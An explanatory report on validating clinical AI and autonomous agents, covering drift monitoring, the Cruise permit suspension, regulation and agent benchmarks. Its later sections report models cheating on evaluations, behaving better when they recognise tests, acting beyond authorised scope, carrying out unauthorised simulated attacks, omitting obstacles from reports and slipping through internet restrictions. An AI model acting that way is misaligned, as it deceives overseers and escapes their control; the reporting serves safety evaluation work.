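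Calibration had already worsened in the first six months, when the AUROC of the ward and sepsis systems was only 0.01 lower. Calibration was worse when more inputs were missing or late, while changes in patient demographics made little difference. A hospital can count missing inputs the same day, so it could use that count as an early warning while it waits for outcomes.

Successful treatment may explain some of the apparent decline, since calibration fell most for the ward and sepsis systems, which prompted staff to act on high-risk patients. The study also covers only one organisation and doesn't name the systems, so other researchers can't easily check the results.

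### What should follow an alarm

The right response depends on the cause, which the hospital often doesn't know when the alarm sounds. It can reduce the system's authority first and investigate afterwards, but only if someone has the power to do so immediately. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, a named person who approves each update, and a plan for returning to the previous version. Here is an invented plan for software that clears chest X-rays unattended:

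| Trigger | Immediate response | Who decides | Condition for restoring authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous miss from a fault likely to recur | Suspend the software | The radiologist on duty | The developer repairs the fault, and the software passes its original gate again |
| The audit score reaches 20 | Radiologists review every report before release | The head of radiology | A new audit meets the original pass mark |
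| Most errors come from one new scanner | Send that scanner's images to radiologists | The imaging manager | The software passes a validation study on that scanner |
| Inputs change, but no extra errors are known | Check five times as many cases for two weeks | The safety officer | The larger audit finds no increase in errors |

Returning to human review requires enough staff to do it. If a radiologist needs three minutes per image, 1,000 images take 50 hours, or about a day's work for seven radiologists. A hospital that has already cut those jobs can't return to review as planned. At the Mayo Clinic, when an algorithm that outlines arteries failed, specialists had to do the work from scratch, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44.

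A false alarm that leads to a week of full review would take up 350 hours of radiologists' time, but waiting a week to be surer of a real decline would mean 70 extra errors in the audit example. Waiting is reasonable if most errors concern extra ribs, but if they are missed cancers, the hospital should accept more false alarms.

Retraining might restore accuracy without giving up the time saved by automation. Subasri and colleagues simulated it for a model that predicts deaths in Toronto hospitals and found that updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. They report that it raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. That figure is hard to believe. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Training on longer periods of data also made the model lose patterns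 it had learned earlier.

The hospital should keep the system's authority reduced until the retrained version has passed its own tests. Retraining won't help if the cause is a broken data feed or a mislabelled scan.

### How California withdrew Cruise's authority

California regulators reduced Cruise's authority in two steps in 2023. In August, after a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. This limited the possible harm during the investigation but did not restrict what each car could do.

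On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about six metres. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the car first stopped, then mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over. Pulling over is normally a way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here this safety response made her injuries worse.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. One crash is weak evidence about a crash rate, but the DMV did not need a statistical test because this crash revealed a fault in software that the whole fleet used. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to fix it.

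The DMV might have acted sooner with better information. It says it first saw the full video on 13 October, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the video the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play it but had connection problems, and that they did not mention the dragging.

Cruise had to meet the DMV's requirements to regain its driverless permits, and the DMV set no date for their return. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the permits.

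### What the rules require

A medical device company can ask the US FDA to approve future updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its X-ray software for new scanners and release the update only if sensitivity stays above 95% on a specified test set. If the FDA approves the plan, the company needs no new application for an update that meets this condition.

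Such plans are voluntary, and the changes should generally keep the device within its intended use, so a company probably couldn't use a plan to turn a tool that advises radiologists into one that reports unattended. In September 2025, the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in actual use, including what should trigger a reassessment. The request created no new duties.

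Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. Other articles require providers to correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules, and require organisations that use a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not set a minimum audit size or a maximum time to detect a decline, so a provider could have a plan under which detecting a doubling of errors takes 40 days.

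These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Separate legislation already requires a surveillance plan for medical devices in Europe.

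### How many devices and hospitals are monitored?

Published evidence on authorised devices is scarce. John Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the public summaries of 691 devices and found that only three reported patient outcomes. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 100 commercial radiology products, 64 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Companies may have unpublished data or plans, but a hospital can't use those to judge a product.

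More hospitals than that carry out some checks of their own. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, but most of those did not check continuously for drift. If that sample includes hospitals without AI, the share among hospitals that use it is higher. Neither figure measures how many cases the hospitals checked. A hospital that reviews 20 cases once a year would count as monitoring its AI, but would almost certainly miss a doubling of errors from 1% to 2%.

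## Can AI agents that take on open-ended tasks be validated in the same way?

A hospital audits X-ray software by counting the images the software got wrong. It is harder to know what to count for an AI agent built on a language model. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to deal with the appointments of a doctor who is off sick. The agent chooses which steps to take and in what order. It might read the calendar, look for free slots, write to patients and change bookings.

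An X-ray is the same whatever the software does, but an agent's first action changes what it faces next. If it writes to patients before it looks for free slots, much of the remaining work will be answering their replies. Two agents given the same 1,000 tasks therefore don't face the same inputs, and there is no fixed P(*x*, *y*) to sample from. Silent trials are also harder to run, because nobody replies to messages that are never sent. Such a trial tests little beyond the first step unless somebody simulates what would follow.

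The model is only one part of what a test measures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the model, the harness (the software that gives it tools and memory), the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. The harness alone can make a large difference to the score. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve benchmarks for agents that work with maps and satellite images. On one of them, the same model answered between 25% and 45% of questions correctly, depending on its harness and tools.

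The model also changes often. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. A clinic that checked 20 tasks a day would have 1,500 results by then. Even if all were correct, the clinic could conclude only that the error rate was below 0.2%, and it might be about to replace that model.

### Errors across many steps

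If an agent gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but an early mistake can also cause errors in every later step.

In a disaster-mapping benchmark, Angelidis and colleagues found that a reference solution beat the best agent by 7 percentage points on tasks with two or three tool calls and by 56 points on tasks with eleven or more. The longer tasks may also have been harder at each step, so accumulated errors might explain only part of the increase in the gap.

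It can also be unclear whether an agent has succeeded. In another benchmark, one agent system scored 79.7% for task success but 25.4% for correct tool calls on the same queries. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) studied 45 real sessions with coding agents. They estimate that 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. Agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, 58% of them without such a check in between. The unchecked work may have been correct, but an organisation could not tell by counting completed items.

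### One success rate, two different agents

Repeated runs of the same task can give different results, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and the environment may change. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that eight independent runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Researchers write this measure as pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task are all correct. If c of n runs were correct, the estimate for that task is

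pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight correct runs out of ten, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%.

An average success rate of 90% could describe either of these agents:

| Over 100 kinds of task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Succeeds 90% of the time on every kind | Always succeeds on 90 kinds, always fails on 10 |
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
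| Kinds of task with eight successes in eight runs, on average | 43 | 90 |

A company could let agent B work unattended on the 90 kinds of task it always completes. It could not trust agent A with any of them unless something caught the failures, such as a test that every piece of code must pass.

Real agents fall between the two. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests. In its retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs but had a pass^8 below 25%. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so many of the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-4o is long out of date, but newer benchmarks often don't measure consistency. Only one of the twelve that Angelidis and colleagues examined repeated its runs, and two of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in its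 ranking were smaller than the variation between runs.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the agent on those tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run continuously. Zhu and Cai add that it doesn't measure how long an agent can safely work unattended either, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

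An agent's time horizon is much shorter if it has to be more reliable. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, but an 80% chance only on tasks that take 32 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released soon afterwards, had a longer 50% horizon in METR's first estimate (4 hours 49 minutes) but a shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes). Which model is better therefore depends on how often the user can accept failure. If the curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max kept the same shape, the model would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 45 seconds, although METR's data can't establish success rates that high.

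The estimate can depend even more on the scoring rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
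| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. A company deciding whether to leave the agent unattended should count cheating as failure, because it wants the task done within the rules. But an agent that admits it couldn't finish then gets the same score as one that hands in a false solution, which is more dangerous, so the company needs the cheating rate separately. METR thinks this rate depends partly on how the instructions are worded, so it can vary between tests.

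### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its measured error rate may not hold in use, and a larger test set will only give a more precise estimate of its error rate under testing.

Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without an error but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it takes the work to be real, so the upper bound on its error rate in real work is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all 3,000, the results give no bound on that rate. Nobody can count the recognised tests exactly, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

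In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding what it had done. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned being tested. When the researchers experimentally changed this awareness, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was being tested and more if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real work.

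Newer models still show evaluation awareness. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Awareness of being in a simulation could also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may take actions it would avoid if they could do real harm. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. Evaluators can't correct the measured rate for this awareness without knowing whether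 it raises or lowers the rate.

One response is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra included a simulation based on how its staff use Codex, its coding agent. Monitoring real work avoids the need for artificial tests, but a model that can recognise tests may also recognise monitoring and behave differently. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. If OpenAI detected much less misbehaviour in a later model, METR might become more worried, because the model could have become better at avoiding detection rather than better behaved.

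METR thinks outsiders need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell these explanations apart, because ordinary tests before release can't distinguish them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations were beginning to work inside the company.

### Separating capability from permission

Several proposals from 2026 would separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it is able to do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at an ExxonMobil technology company, grade both on five-level scales in *Separating Capability from Permission*. An agent's capability sets the highest permission level it could receive, and a risk review determines the level it gets. At the third permission level, an agent may act if a person approves the action, the action is reversible, or the harm can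 be limited in another way. A change to stored code can qualify as reversible, but a command to a chemical plant does not.

Angelidis and colleagues found some support for this separation. On one benchmark, the model best at solvable tasks rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while another model rejected 90%. Across three benchmarks, they found no significant correlation between solving tasks and rejecting unsolvable ones, although each comparison covered only 8 to 11 models. They propose a ladder for agents that produce maps in emergencies, with each step up requiring more evidence.

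In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) propose that organisations define an "operating envelope", which sets out the actions an agent may take and the conditions in which it must refer a case to a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes six levels for robots, and Khan and K S suggest levels for coding agents. The table shows what evidence each proposal requires and whether anyone has tried it.

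| Proposal | Evidence it requires | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | An assessment of capability, then of impact, reversibility and accountability | Applied to one deployed data-engineering agent |
| Angelidis and colleagues | Repeated runs, replays of past emergencies, then live events with nothing released | Design only |
| Cuneo and colleagues | Tests of the whole system, including the controls that limit it | Fictional bank example |
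| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | Tests and operating records for one robot, task and environment | Design only |
| Khan and K S | Proof that somebody or something checked the agent's work | Measurement tool run on 45 sessions; levels only designed |

Testing a set of levels on one deployed agent can show that reviewers can apply the levels, but not that the levels prevent harmful errors. Showing that would require comparing error rates between agents whose permissions followed the levels and similar agents whose permissions did not. Angelidis and colleagues also let each emergency service set its own pass marks, so their levels specify what to measure but not how good the result must be. They conclude that current evidence justifies only assistive roles for these agents.

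### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done and at "scope authorization". It would go ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

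OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next version was more capable but worse at this, which evidence about Astra would not have revealed. An organisation therefore can't assume that an upgrade will respect limits as well as the version it tested.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when a task gets difficult. This resembles the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A test has to measure both unnecessary questions and unauthorised actions, because a model that asks about everything is safe but saves little work, and one that never asks will sometimes overstep.

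The decision shows that a failed safety test can stop a commercial release, but the report gives neither the model's scores nor the pass mark, so outsiders can't judge how strict the test was. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often omitted known obstacles from its reports.

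### Can permissions keep an agent within its tested tasks?

One answer to these difficulties is to make the agent's job small enough to test. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent whose work passes through automatic tests may be easier to verify than a stronger general one. If the clinic's agent could only move appointments between free slots, the clinic could list what might go wrong and apply the rule of three to that task alone. It also helps if mistakes can be reversed. If the agent made a mistake in 2% of moves and staff caught and reversed nine in ten of those before a patient noticed, only 0.2% of moves would cause trouble. This depends on someone checking the agent's work, which often didn't happen in the sessions that Khan and K S studied.

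The opposing view is that a general agent can too easily end up doing tasks outside any tested list. If an agent chooses one of 20 tools at each of ten steps, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion, and tests can cover hardly any of them. Reversible steps can also have irreversible results. An agent that enters a wrong price in an online shop can correct it a minute later, but customers may already have bought at that price. GPT-6.1 Astra's test results also suggest that a capable model may not stay within its authorised scope.

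That last objection is strongest when the limits are only instructions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI's advice to developers includes prompts that tell the model to continue on reasonable, reversible assumptions and to check before irreversible actions. This leaves the model to judge what is reversible. Cuneo and colleagues recommend also enforcing the important prohibitions, where feasible, in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's own interpretation. If the clinic's agent has no access to medical records, it can't change them, however it interprets its instructions.

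Technical limits can also have faults. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions, and monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. An organisation therefore has to test its restrictions separately from the agent.

Narrow permissions make validation possible, but they also remove much of the reason for using a general agent, which is its ability to handle tasks nobody listed. The clinic can give the agent more authority over some steps than others. Once the agent has moved 1,000 appointments without an error, the clinic could let it reschedule unattended but have staff approve its messages to patients, since nobody can take back a message that a patient has read. For a new kind of request, the agent could prepare a plan and wait for approval.
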